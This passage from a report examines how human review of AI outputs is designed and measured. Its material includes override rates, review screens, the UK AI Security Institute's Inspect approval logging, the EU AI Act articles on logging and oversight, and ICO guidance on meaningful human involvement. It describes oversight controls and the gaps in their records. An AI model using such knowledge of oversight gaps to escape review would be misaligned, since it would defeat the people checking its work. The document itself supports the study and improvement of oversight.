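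The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator for data protection and freedom of information, quotes the Home Office's account. The Home Office says that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encourages staff to reject one when the action isn't appropriate. IPIC applies written rules and is "not trained". Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because a member of staff still has to enter it in the main casework system.

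The ICO accepted this description while deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of some documents. It did not examine how carefully caseworkers review the recommendations.

Both accounts could be accurate, because an explanation takes just as long to write when there is no target for acceptances. But neither document gives an acceptance rate or a review time, so they can't show whether the design has the effect that Privacy International fears. The question still matters because *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, lists IPIC among the tools that the immigration system is trialling or using.

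If a benchmark required reviewers to write a reason only when they reject the AI's output, the override rate would fall for reasons unrelated to the AI's quality. A reviewer with a slight doubt can approve in one click or spend a minute explaining a rejection, and some will approve. The simplest remedy is to require the same effort for both decisions, such as a one-line reason for each, or for a random sample of each. Organisers can test whether the requirement affects the override rate by randomly varying which decision needs a reason.

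It can be sensible to make agreeing with the AI harder than overriding it, or the reverse, if one mistake is worse than the other. Duolingo's revised guidelines required extra work from proctors who agreed with the AI's accusation. Whichever decision takes more work, the benchmark should publish a screenshot of the review screen, because nobody can interpret an override rate without knowing how much effort an override took.

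A button can also combine two questions. In another example from Duolingo, Ortmann Lee describes an AI that looks for headphones in recordings of test takers. The old screen showed proctors that the AI had detected headphones and gave them a yes-or-no choice on whether to flag the session. When the test taker was wearing a hearing aid, the AI had correctly spotted a headphone-like object, but there was no reason to penalise the test taker. Proctors therefore chose "no", and the log recorded an AI mistake. In the better design, proctors answer separately whether the detection is right and whether a penalty is due.

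Suppose a detector raises 100 headphone alerts. In 70, the test taker is wearing headphones, in 20 a hearing aid, and in 10 nothing. A careful proctor with only the single button would reject 30 alerts, so the detector would seem to be right 70% of the time, even though it had correctly spotted a headphone-like object 90% of the time. If Duolingo trained the next detector on those answers, the 20 rejected hearing-aid alerts would teach it to ignore objects it should notice.

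Software reviews have the same ambiguity. A reviewer might approve the faulty surcharge code because no customer currently sends parcels of exactly 20 kg, or reject sound code because the company has frozen changes before a holiday. Reviewers should answer "Is this repair correct?" and "Should we release it now?" separately, because only the first answer can be compared with the grader's result.

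### What existing tools and checklists cover

Organisers can use existing software for some of this. Inspect is an open-source framework for running AI evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In the version documented in 2025, an evaluation can pause before an agent uses a tool, for example to run a command, so that a person can approve, change, reject or escalate the action, or stop the run. The log stores the proposed action, the decision, any changed version and any explanation, which covers several rows of the table above.

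But each approval entry in Inspect has one timestamp, so it doesn't record both when the request appeared and when the person answered. It also has no standard field for the evidence the reviewer opened, their confidence or an earlier judgement. Each entry covers an individual action, so a final sign-off on the finished work needs its own record. Organisers can add the missing fields with custom approval code, but two teams may define them differently.

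Inspect also lets a person do the task in the same computing environment as the agent. It can record the terminal session and the time worked, which is most of what a human-alone baseline requires. The organiser can let participants check their score during the task, but should log each check, because a person who has seen a failing score is no longer judging the work independently.

Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations, found many of them poorly designed or poorly documented, and published a checklist for such baselines in 2025. It covers matters such as who the participants were, how researchers recruited and paid them, and what instructions they received. A benchmark that followed it would give readers a much better idea of what "human performance" meant. But the checklist is for studies of people who do the task themselves for comparison with an AI, rather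 than people who review an AI's work, so an organiser could complete it properly and still publish no catch rate, override rate or review time.

The organiser can get much of the raw log from Inspect and follow the checklist for the human-alone baseline, but still has to work out which approvals were wrong and publish the result.

### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act puts its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit and border control. Three of its articles concern the records and the people:

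| Article | Main duty | Does it require override rates or review times? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor its operation | No |
| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output | No |
| 26 | The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months | No |

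Article 12 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database, any input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the match. The identities are close to a record of who signed off, but the start and end times cover the use of the system, so they don't show how long anyone spent on a particular match.

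As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. That date has since moved, and McClune writes that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027. McClune also complains that nobody says exactly how to provide the oversight or who the person is. That's a little harsh, because Article 26 does describe the person's qualifications. The complaint is fair about measurement, since a company could meet the logging duty by recording every approval and never calculate how many were wrong. The duties rarely apply to a benchmark anyway, because the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market.

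The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation can avoid those restrictions by involving a person, so regulators have had to define what counts as involvement. European guidance from 2018 requires the involvement to be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. British law now includes the phrase "meaningful human involvement".

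The 2023 version of the ICO's guidance on AI comes closest to recommending that organisations measure an override rate. It advises them to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the AI's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed it, their decisions may count as fully automated. The guidance covers how to comply, but sets no minimum rejection rate or review time.
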